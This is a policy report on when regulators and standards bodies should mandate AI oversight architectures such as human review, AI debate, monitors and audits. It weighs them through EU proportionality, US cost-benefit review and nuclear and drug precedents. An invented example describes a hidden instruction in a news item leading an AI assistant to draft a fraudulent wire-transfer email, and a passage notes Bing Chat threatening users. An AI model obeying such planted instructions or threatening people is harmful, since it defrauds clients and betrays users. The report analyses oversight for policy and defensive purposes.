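# How regulators and standards bodies decide whether to require a new AI oversight architecture

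## What an AI oversight architecture is and how one becomes compulsory

An AI oversight architecture is an arrangement of people, AI systems and procedures that checks what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. A hospital that uses software to flag bleeding on head scans has one if radiologists confirm the flags, a senior colleague audits their diagnoses and a safety officer monitors the software for a decline in accuracy, even if nobody there uses the term. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies now receive proposals to turn such arrangements into mandates, which are rules that make a measure compulsory, with a penalty or loss of market access for not complying.

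The hospital example comes from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight. They separate the task layer, where clinicians and software produce a diagnosis, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. Oversight can also happen at different speeds. A radiologist corrects one faulty report on the spot, while a developer retrains the software after noticing weeks of drifting results, and a compliance officer may order the retraining based on patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, so even diligent review falls short if it doesn't reduce harm to patients.

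### The main kinds

In human review, a person sees the system's output and can reject it. Legislators know this kind of oversight best, and the EU's AI Act already requires it in some form for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring or policing software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026), a review of the research literature, lists its typical weaknesses as approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes.

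A second AI system can do the checking instead. It might read the first system's output and raise an alarm, or argue against the first system in front of a judge, as in AI debate. Software can read all of the output, while a person reads only a sample. But two systems built in similar ways may share blind spots, and Syed and colleagues list convergence on an incorrect view and bias in the judge as the characteristic problems of debate.

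Layered classifiers and monitors divide oversight among many small components. Classifiers are models that label text as permitted or forbidden, and they screen a system's inputs and outputs. Monitors watch the actions of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers usually also limit what an agent can access. No single component has to be very reliable, as long as the components do not all miss the same attack.

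Logging and incident reporting work mostly after the event. The operator keeps records of what the system did and tells an authority when something goes badly wrong. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from January 2027 New York will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

In an outside audit, an independent organisation examines the controls and the evidence that they operate. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo such audits from 2027. California has begun by regulating the auditors. From 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, only registered firms may sell audits of the controls that state law requires, and no auditor may evaluate its own earlier work.

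### What makes an architecture large and complex

Some oversight measures are simple, such as a blocklist of forbidden words, which an engineer can switch off in an afternoon. The proposals that trouble regulators have many interacting parts. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that any deployed oversight system needs five layers: readable records of what the AI system did, a specification of what it may do that software can check, a barrier between the system and the things it can affect, ongoing evaluation, and a way to escalate problems to a person who can intervene.

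An invented financial firm illustrates the dependence between layers. Its AI assistant reads client records and news, and its only permitted action is to draft emails for a manager to approve. After four months without incident, an attacker plants a news item containing hidden instructions, and the assistant drafts an email advising a client to wire money to the attacker's account. The busy manager makes small edits and sends it. The firm had logs, a tightly limited assistant and a human reviewer, but it lacked a written rule that news could inform a summary and never produce a recommendation to act. The example isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a firm could satisfy mandates for human review and logging and still lose the money.

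A large architecture is also harder to put in place because it needs new staff, with training and time to do the work. It may need access to a model's internals, which the company answerable for the product often does not have. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the provider of an AI agent and the provider of its underlying model can be different legal entities with different obligations. A large architecture also changes every deployment, so a provider with forty customers may have to rebuild forty workflows.

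A commentator on Mondaq, a legal news site, distinguishes a stated control ("AI-generated work must receive human review") from the mechanism that puts it into practice and the evidence that it worked. A reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day satisfies the stated control but may not have time to review each one properly. Lawmakers can easily write stated controls, and inspectors can ask for evidence, but the mechanism is the hardest part for them to require or check. Each component added to an oversight architecture is another place where the mechanism can be missing.

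### From statute to guidance

The strongest way to make an architecture compulsory is for a legislature to pass a statute. In the EU, the legislature is the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. An American example is New York's RAISE Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers earning over $500 million a year, who must publish safety frameworks and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

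Agency rules rank below statutes. Legislatures leave details to a specialised body, which can move faster but only within the powers that the statute grants. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes how a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services implements the Act, and how departmental guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for one of the reports. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if, for instance, the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard or miss their deadline, according to the Commission's *Article 41* page. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and a committee of member states votes on the draft. A provider that departs from the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

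A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that puts a law's requirements into technical terms. Expert committees at CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, draft it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but according to the Commission, once it has cited a standard, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the law, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on them. For a small provider without a legal department, this can make the standard compulsory in practice. The drafters therefore hold a good deal of power, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration, pressed the Commission for more openness about their work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency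 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The buyer sets a procurement condition, and it binds only suppliers who want the contract. Kumar and Jha report that US federal agencies are adopting the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, as a purchasing requirement, although NIST wrote it as a voluntary document.

Guidance is not directly binding, so its force depends on how courts and insurers use it. A court may treat published guidance as the norm when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and an insurer may refuse to cover a firm that ignores it. California's auditor laws work in a similar way. Developers do not have to commission an audit, but having one can help to mitigate liability for harm. The EU's codes of practice are also among the less binding instruments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, says in its recitals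 that the codes have "limited legal effect" and provide no presumption of conformity.

Governments can move quickly from voluntary measures toward stronger ones. California's governor signed the voluntary audit scheme on 9 September 2026. Nine days later he issued an executive order that raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

### Two ways to be wrong

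A regulator or standards body can err by requiring an architecture that does not work or by failing to require one that does. Failing to require a working safeguard allows harm that it would have prevented. Requiring a useless one wastes money and staff time, and may be worse than having no safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A company that believes its reviewers will catch mistakes may also take fewer precautions elsewhere.

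A regulator that has required too little can usually add a rule when better evidence arrives, but removing a rule is harder. Even postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems took eight months. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards meant to help companies comply were late, as were the national authorities. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. For these duties, it mainly moved the dates, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Withdrawing a duty outright would presumably have met more resistance.

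Procedure is not the only obstacle to repeal. By the time doubts arise, companies have hired the reviewers and rebuilt their products, and a compliance industry has an interest in keeping the rule. Officials who repeal a safeguard also expect blame for the next accident, whatever caused it. The worst obstacle may be that once every provider runs the same architecture, there are no providers without it to compare them with.

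Waiting also carries risks. A later rule does not help people harmed in the meantime, and when the harm is irreversible, the mistake of not acting cannot be undone.

### Reading a claimed gain

How likely each error is depends on the evidence, and four statistical ideas are enough to follow most of the arguments. Suppose a bank tests a new oversight architecture on 200 loan decisions and handles another 200 with its existing procedure. In this invented example, reviewers decide 140 cases (70%) correctly under the existing procedure and 152 (76%) under the new architecture.

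The baseline is the existing procedure, against which the bank compares the new one. The effect size is the gain over the baseline, here six percentage points, or 12 fewer mistakes per 200 decisions. It depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If adding a second human reader, with no new technology, would have raised the score to 75%, the architecture's gain over that cheaper alternative is one point.

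Six points could also be luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. For a difference between two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* cases in each group, the usual approximation is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

which for the bank gives 6 ± 8.7 points, or roughly −3 to +15. Those results fit a large improvement, and they also fit a small deterioration. With 2,000 decisions in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points, and the bank could be fairly confident of some gain.

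A gain can be measured precisely and still not be worthwhile. With 20,000 decisions in each group, a rise from 70% to 71% would have a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.9 points. That is statistically detectable, but a regulator would still have to decide whether one point justifies new staff at every provider.

Replication means repeating the study, preferably by other people on other systems. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for the possibility that the bank's reviewers were unusually careful because they knew they were being watched, or that another AI system makes different kinds of mistakes. Replication also guards against selection. If forty teams test forty useless architectures, on average one of them will get an interval entirely above zero, and that team is the most likely to approach a regulator.

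### A hypothetical proposal

This report applies the tests to a hypothetical request for a regulator to require every provider of a high-risk AI system to run an AI debate, judged by a human, before each consequential decision.

For example, an employer's screening software might recommend rejecting a job applicant. Before the rejection goes out, one AI system argues for it and another argues for an interview, each attacking the other's reasoning, and a recruiter reads the exchange and decides. Supporters would argue that a recruiter who could not find the flaw in a recommendation alone may recognise it when an opponent points it out. Sceptics would answer that the more persuasive system may win whether or not it is right. The natural baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for its answer unopposed. The regulator would also want to know how well the recruiter decides with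 only the applicant's file.

The proposal adds two AI systems to each decision, along with a judge who has time to read what they write, a record of the exchange and a procedure for when the judge disagrees with the software. It could be introduced by several of the routes above, as an amendment to the AI Act, a common specification from the Commission or a clause in the harmonised standard on human oversight. It doesn't specify which decisions count as consequential or what qualifies a person to judge. It also places the duty on providers, the companies that build and sell the systems, although in most cases the judge would work for the customer.

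## The legal tests a requirement must pass

The test a requirement must pass depends on who writes it. Proportionality binds the EU's institutions, so the EU's Court of Justice can strike down both laws that Parliament and the Council adopt and specifications that the Commission writes. In the United States, a federal agency weighs costs and benefits under instructions from the White House, and a court can set its rule aside if the agency reasoned badly. Congress and the state legislatures face neither American test. For example, no federal rule obliged New York's legislators to analyse the costs and benefits of the RAISE Act before they passed it.

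### Proportionality, step by step

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how the EU's proportionality test applies to AI. It focuses on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how dangerous that might be. The AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to run evaluations since August 2025, and the article examines how much testing a regulator can justifiably demand. It grew out of workshops convened by the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Several of the authors work there but write in a personal capacity, so the article binds neither the Commission nor the courts.

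A measure must first be suitable, which means it must serve the purpose of the law behind it consistently and systematically, and reach some minimum level of effectiveness. An evaluation is effective if it provides information about the risk, and Mougan and colleagues judge this by four criteria. A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of actual use, so a test of hacking ability should include noisy inputs and incomplete information. A sensitive evaluation detects meaningful changes in performance, which is impossible if every model gets full marks or every model fails. A specific evaluation measures a capability that could contribute to the harm being assessed. A rigorous evaluation follows measurement science and produces valid and reliable results. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Mougan and colleagues leave the required level to case-by-case judgment.

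A suitable measure must also be necessary, meaning that no other measure works at least as well and imposes a lower burden. The burden includes intrusion, for example when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt its deployment. It also includes the resources needed to develop the evaluation and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. Deciding whether two evaluations are equally effective is hard because one may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. If the remaining differences are negligible, Mougan and colleagues would treat the two as equally effective, and only the less burdensome one would count as necessary.

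Finally, the measure must be balanced, meaning its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. A regulator can ask for more when a model looks more dangerous and less when the provider is small. The paper adds that constraints a provider has imposed on itself should count for less.

In symbols, with *E*(*x*) for the effectiveness of an option *x* and *B*(*x*) for its burden, the first two steps are:

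- suitable: *E*(*x*) ≥ *E*ₘᵢₙ
- necessary: there is no option *y* with *E*(*y*) ≥ *E*(*x*) and *B*(*y*) < *B*(*x*)

Mougan and colleagues draw this as a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each point is one particular evaluation, and each evaluation method forms a curve, because evaluators can usually learn more by accepting more burden, for instance by using a larger sample. The options that pass the necessity test form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other option is equally effective and less burdensome. The test therefore leaves a range of options, from the least burdensome and least effective to the most burdensome and most effective. Balancing then means choosing one of them.

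One worked example applies this to a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compares three methods of evaluation. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the code segments that contain deliberately planted flaws, so a model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and covers more kinds of task, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and tests everything from discovery to exploitation, but appears to be the most expensive.

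All three evaluations pass the necessity test, since each offers a level of effectiveness that the other two cannot match at lower cost. For the balancing step, the authors suggest that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the costlier methods only if signs of higher risk appear. They rank the three in words, without costs or scores, and concede that nobody yet has a method for determining the minimum effectiveness required or for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective. A regulator can therefore use the framework to identify what to compare, but not yet to make the comparison.

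Courts do not redo the comparison either. The Court of Justice gives regulators latitude when a decision depends on complex technical evidence, and Mougan and colleagues trace this to its 1991 judgment in *Technische Universität München*, about customs duty on an imported electron microscope. The latitude is limited, and in that case the Court declared the Commission's decision invalid, partly because the experts the Commission had consulted lacked the relevant knowledge.

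### From evaluations to oversight architectures

The three steps apply to any EU measure, including a mandate for an oversight architecture. An evaluation is effective if it produces information, whereas an oversight architecture has to prevent harm. The four criteria for suitability therefore apply to the study that supports the architecture. A realistic study of human review would use reviewers with ordinary training and workloads. A sensitive one would use cases that reviewers sometimes get wrong, because a new architecture can't improve on a perfect score. The regulator still has to ask whether the gain in the study would mean fewer people harmed.

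Evaluations mostly cost the provider money, whereas a new oversight architecture changes the work of the provider's customers and may delay decisions for the people those decisions affect. The architecture is also harder to scale up in steps. An evaluator who gets a worrying result can run a more demanding test the following week, but a hospital can't hire and train reviewers that quickly. A regulator can still proceed in steps by requiring the heavier architecture only for riskier decisions.

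### What the precautionary principle adds

The precautionary principle lets public authorities act against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled how likely it is. It is a binding principle of EU administrative law, and advocates of AI mandates often appeal to it. Precautionary measures must still be proportionate, as the European Commission wrote in its 2000 communication on the principle, which Mougan and colleagues cite. The Commission added that authorities should examine the measures' costs and benefits and review the measures as new evidence arrives. For evaluations, Mougan and colleagues see little conflict between precaution and proportionality. A regulator who isn't yet confident about a model's risk can keep asking for more demanding tests, and the need for adequate confidence counts heavily in judging whether those tests are proportionate.

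The precautionary principle lets regulators act while they are uncertain about a danger. It gives less support to mandating an untested oversight architecture, because the regulator is then also uncertain about the remedy. A serious threat is a reason to act, but it doesn't make any particular safeguard more likely to work. Still, if the harm would be irreversible and nobody has a proven remedy, a cheap and reversible attempt may be better than none. Precaution therefore supports interim measures better than it supports a permanent duty on thousands of companies.

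### Cost-benefit analysis in the United States

US federal agencies start from a more sceptical position. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) tells them to regulate only where the law requires it, where they need to interpret the law, or where there is a compelling public need such as a market failure. It also tells them to compare the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including not regulating. Under an executive order from early that year (White House, 2025), an agency that wants a new regulation must also identify ten existing ones for elimination.

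The method for the analysis comes from Circular A-4, a document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules for the president. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but the same 2025 order told OMB to restore it, and OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The choice of version can change the result because the 2003 circular asks agencies to discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. Preventing a $100 million accident 20 years from now is worth about $67 million today at 2%, but $55 million at 3% and only $26 million at 7%. Safeguards with immediate costs and distant benefits therefore look worse under the current text. Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers for the 2023 draft, revisits his comments in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted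 to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) and still favours a revision, with some caveats.

Agencies often can't put a value on the harm a rule would prevent. For such cases, the 2003 circular suggests a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. If an oversight architecture costs *C* more per decision than the baseline and reduces the share of wrong decisions by *g*, it breaks even when the average mistake does *C*/*g* worth of damage. Suppose the bank in the earlier example pays an extra $12 per decision and reduces its share of wrong decisions by six percentage points. The average mistake must do at least $200 of damage for the bank to break even. If the true reduction is one point, the figure rises to $1,200. An agency can sometimes judge whether the average mistake does more than $1,200 of damage even if it can't estimate the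 exact amount.

### Court review and the passive restraint case

After an agency decides, a court can examine its reasoning. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required car makers to install passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, before the requirement took effect, the department's road safety agency dropped it. Nearly all manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency said it could no longer predict that many more people would wear seat belts.

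The Court ruled against the agency. All nine justices objected that it had never considered requiring airbags alone, the obvious answer to a problem with belts. A majority of five also rejected its reasoning on the belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. The agency doubted that the surveys would generalise, because those cars had devices that discouraged drivers from detaching the belt. The doubt was fair, but the majority held that an agency can't justify its choice merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and connect it to its decision.

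The ruling doesn't force agencies to regulate whenever the evidence is uncertain. In a later brief, the Justice Department read it as confirming that uncertainty is a sufficient reason to decline to put a safety standard into effect. But the Court said an agency must give a fuller explanation for rescinding a rule than for never adopting it. An American agency could therefore turn down a mandate for AI debate by explaining why the evidence is too thin. If it adopted the mandate and later repealed it, it would have to explain what the evidence showed and why a narrower version of the rule wouldn't be enough.

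### The "gold standard science" order

Since May 2025, federal agencies have also had to follow the White House's executive order on the quality of the science they use, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). The order lists nine qualities that science should have, starting with reproducibility and including openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review, and a willingness to accept negative results. When agencies use science in their decisions, they must weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, taking replicability into account. They must also document their uncertainties and, for influential findings, publish the underlying data and models, with exceptions for security and confidential business information.

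The order doesn't specify how many replications are enough or define "reproducible". Scientists often use that word to mean getting the same result again from the same data, which is less demanding than replication. An AI company could meet that definition by releasing its data and code, even if nobody had tried its oversight method on another system.

The order is also the clearest contrast with the EU. Under it, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. President Trump gave the example of a fisheries agency that lost in court after basing its opinion on a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was very likely wrong. An American regulator who justified an AI mandate by a remote catastrophe would have to be open about how unlikely it was. The order has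 limited force, though, because it covers only the scientific part of a decision, OMB can waive its requirements, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

### "Substantial" in nuclear regulation

None of these tests specifies how large a gain must be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer, because it often wants to change plants that are already running. It calls such a change a backfit. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, which reproduces the federal rule 10 CFR 50.109, the term covers new equipment, new procedures and a new organisation of the work, so an extra reviewer in the control room would count. The NRC may require a backfit only if a documented analysis finds "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and finds that the increase justifies the cost to that plant. A small gain is therefore not enough, even if the change is cheap.

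The size test doesn't apply when a plant is breaking existing rules or when the NRC considers a change necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum that the public is owed. The NRC drew the line between adequate and additional protection when it rewrote the rule after a 1987 court ruling (NRC, 1998). An AI regulator with a similar rule would first have to decide whether a proposed architecture was part of the minimum or went beyond it, and supporters would have a strong incentive to call it part of the minimum.

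The rule doesn't define "substantial" by a number, but the NRC can calculate costs and benefits in a way that AI regulators can't. For example, the NRC staff (1997) estimated the costs and benefits of the station blackout rule, which deals with plants that lose all their alternating-current power, after it had taken effect. They measured the benefit in person-rems, a unit of radiation dose added up over a population. The industry had spent slightly less than $5,000 for each person-rem averted, and the staff valued the benefit at a little over $5,000, so the rule roughly broke even on average. A few plants that had spent millions pushed up the average cost. Nuclear engineers can make such estimates because they have models that link the failure of a component to the probability of an accident. No comparable model links an AI reviewer's mistakes to the harm that follows.

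Even the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers qualitative reasons as well as numbers. After the Fukushima accident, it ordered some reactors to install vents that would work in a severe accident, and it lists both quantitative and qualitative reasons for finding that safety gain substantial. The qualitative reasons concerned defence in depth, the practice of keeping several independent layers of protection. Advocates of layered AI oversight could make the same argument, but they would have to show that their layers are independent.

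Two other features of the rule would suit AI oversight. The NRC must consider whether a backfit would make a plant more complex and thereby affect safety, so added complexity counts as a possible hazard as well as a cost. The operator can also ordinarily choose among methods that would achieve adequate protection. The rule's wording may change, since the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026 to remove outdated requirements and increase flexibility (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

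### Two drug trials, or one

US federal law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and for decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took that to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials. The second trial reduces the risk of a false positive. Researchers usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work, which is 250 in 10,000. If two independent trials must both succeed, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, if useless oversight architectures each had to pass two independent tests, about one in 1,600 would succeed, compared with one in 40 in the earlier example of single tests.

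Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory findings about how the drug works. In February 2026 two FDA leaders announced that one trial would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026) argued in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that researchers now understand drugs well enough to judge them in several ways at once, and that a further trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They also pointed out that repeating a trial doesn't fix a bad design. If researchers compare a drug with an outdated treatment, even four trials can all give misleading results.

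Both men then left the agency, and their default did not become a rule. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a June notice about revised draft guidance, explains how companies can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. The draft is not binding and does not make one trial the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). In July the acting commissioner wrote that an earlier journal article by the two men had not communicated FDA policy.

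The FDA's practice changed before its guidance did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. He worries about what this means for the strength of the evidence. By another count, reported in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66% of the new molecular entities that the agency's drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial.

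According to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the June draft requires stronger confirmatory evidence when the single trial is less persuasive. A "highly persuasive" trial has an outcome that matters to patients, a large and statistically strong effect, and consistent results across subgroups. The FDA may accept more uncertainty for serious diseases without good treatments, but it still requires substantial evidence.

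AI oversight would be a poor candidate for the one-trial route. Prasad and Makary, who wanted to relax the rule, would still ask for more studies when a treatment's mechanism is vague or when the trial measures a short-term or substitute outcome. Supporters of AI debate can explain why an opponent's objections might help a judge, but they have no equivalent of a drug's known effect on a biological target. A laboratory study would also probably measure correct answers to test questions, which is a substitute for what the regulator cares about, such as fewer qualified applicants being turned down for jobs. On the FDA's reasoning, a second independent study is more justified for debate than for most drugs.

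### The debate proposal under the EU test

The aim of the hypothetical debate mandate raises no legal difficulty, because the AI Act already seeks to protect people from harmful automated decisions through human oversight. Suitability also requires the measure to pursue that aim consistently. Until the regulator defines "consequential", one provider might use debate only for rejections while another used it for every ranking of candidates. Experiments must show whether debate reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. A later section examines that question, and this one assumes that it does.

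The proposal would then have to pass the necessity test against the alternatives. The invented figures below show how an employer's recruiters might perform on 100 applications under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| One recruiter reads the file | 70 | 10 |
| Two recruiters read the file | 75 | 20 |
| Consultancy on every decision | 74 | 25 |
| Debate only where the recruiter and the software disagree | 75 | 17 |
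| Debate on every decision | 76 | 45 |

Consultancy fails the necessity test because two recruiters make fewer mistakes in less time. Adding a second recruiter also fails, because selective debate does equally well in three fewer hours. On the scores alone, debate on every decision would pass, since no other arrangement reaches 76. But if the employer had tried each arrangement on 200 applications, the 95% confidence interval for its one-point lead over selective debate would run from about −7 to +9 points. Distinguishing a one-point gap from chance would take more than 14,000 applications under each arrangement. On the evidence available, the regulator would have no good reason to call debate on every decision more effective than selective debate, which takes 28 fewer hours, so the proposal as drafted would fail the necessity test.

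A requirement for universal debate could pass the test with different numbers. If universal debate brought 85 correct decisions, no less burdensome arrangement would match it, and the regulator would then weigh the gain against the burden. The result depends on the gap between universal debate and the best of the less burdensome alternatives. A study that compared debate only with a single recruiter would find a gain of six points, but the regulator couldn't apply the test without results for those alternatives.

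At the balancing step, a small provider could argue that it bears a duty it did not choose, even though the judge works for its customers. The regulator would also have to decide how much an uncertain benefit should count. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a benefit which depends on an inference should carry weight in a proportionality assessment only as far as evidence supports the inference. Their concern is AI systems that draw conclusions about people, such as hiring software that predicts how long applicants will stay and treats a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness. The argument applies equally to a regulator who infers from a laboratory result that debate will protect job applicants. If the study used paid volunteers and general-knowledge questions, the regulator should count only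 part of the measured gain.

The Court of Justice leaves complex technical assessments largely to the institutions, so the Commission could perhaps adopt a universal debate requirement on weak evidence and still win in court. Most of the scrutiny therefore has to come before adoption, from the officials and standards committees who choose which alternatives to test.

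## How strong the evidence should be

A regulator can meet every legal test without knowing how sure it needs to be that a new oversight architecture works. EU courts leave most of that judgment to the EU's institutions, and American courts ask agencies to explain their evidence but don't specify how strong it must be. AI researchers have argued about this since 2024. Some want strong evidence before governments take costly measures, while others reply that governments that wait for strong evidence won't get it.

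### The case for a high bar

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his explanation that risk management should be "rooted in science and fact". It also quotes a letter in which members of Congress from California told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

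That year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-signatories published a more careful version of the position. They wanted scientific understanding to inform AI policy in general, but they kept the demanding test for "highly committal" policy, where the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The distinction makes sense because a government should know more before it imposes an expense it can't undo. It can close a register of AI models the next year, but thousands of companies made to rebuild their products can't recover what they spent.

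The signatories also listed milestones to reach first, including research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. For example, the signatories asked for a taxonomy of risks, although researchers had already published a large database of AI risks with a taxonomy. Opponents of regulation can always claim that a vague milestone hasn't been reached.

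By July 2025 the same 17 people, joined by three others, were asking governments to help produce the evidence. They wanted incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe AI systems in good faith.

The 2024 standard and much of the public argument concern evidence about the risk. A regulator considering a new oversight architecture also needs evidence about the remedy.

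### What a high bar leaves out

Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable but object that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of what could be known. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a language model's openly hostile remarks about a group are easier to detect than the subtler associations that remain after developers train those remarks away. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. A regulator that waits for evidence to accumulate will tend to neglect harms that are hard to study or haven't happened yet.

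Casper and colleagues also suspect the motives of some people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same request to delay regulation, and the paper points out that five of the 17 signatories, including Meta's vice president for AI research and several founders of technology companies, had industry ties that the statement didn't disclose. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument, but they don't refute it. A better test of sincerity is whether people who ask for more evidence also support the measures that would produce it. The signatories supported such measures in their 2025 recommendations, unlike a lobbyist who calls the evidence thin but opposes incident reporting.

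### Rules that can come before the evidence

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dispute by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is a process requirement. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, though it need not. But they think it is a reason to adopt process requirements, because governments come to understand the risks through these rules.

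They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, internal and independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute. Since then, New York and California have set deadlines for reporting incidents.

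Most of the 15 concern documentation, because a company with no duty to record dangers has a legal reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer could use engineers' emails about a possible defect in court. Compulsory records would remove the option of leaving dangers unrecorded, and if courts could compare developers' records, a careless developer would look bad beside its peers.

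One objection Casper and colleagues consider is that 15 duties would burden developers too much. They answer that paperwork costs far less than substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list. This answer is convincing for those companies but weaker for a small provider with no compliance staff, which is why Casper and colleagues direct most of the duties at developers of the most advanced systems.

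The other objection is that records collected now will lead to heavier rules and more lawsuits later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. That is fair, but it assumes that officials can interpret the information well. Developers write most of these records and know far more about their systems than any official does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. The argument for the other documents therefore depends on independent assessment, which is also on the list.

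The distinction fits oversight architectures poorly. A duty to hold an AI debate before each decision is formally a process requirement, because it governs how a provider works and leaves open what its software may decide. Yet in the invented hiring example, debate took 45 staff hours per 100 applications, compared with 10 for a single recruiter. The regulator would also learn little from the duty, because there would be no comparison group. Casper and colleagues defend process requirements because they impose little burden and produce evidence, and the debate mandate has neither advantage. Their argument does support requiring providers to log decisions, report serious mistakes and let outsiders check a sample. Those records would show how often recruiters err now, which a regulator needs to know before it can judge any improvement.

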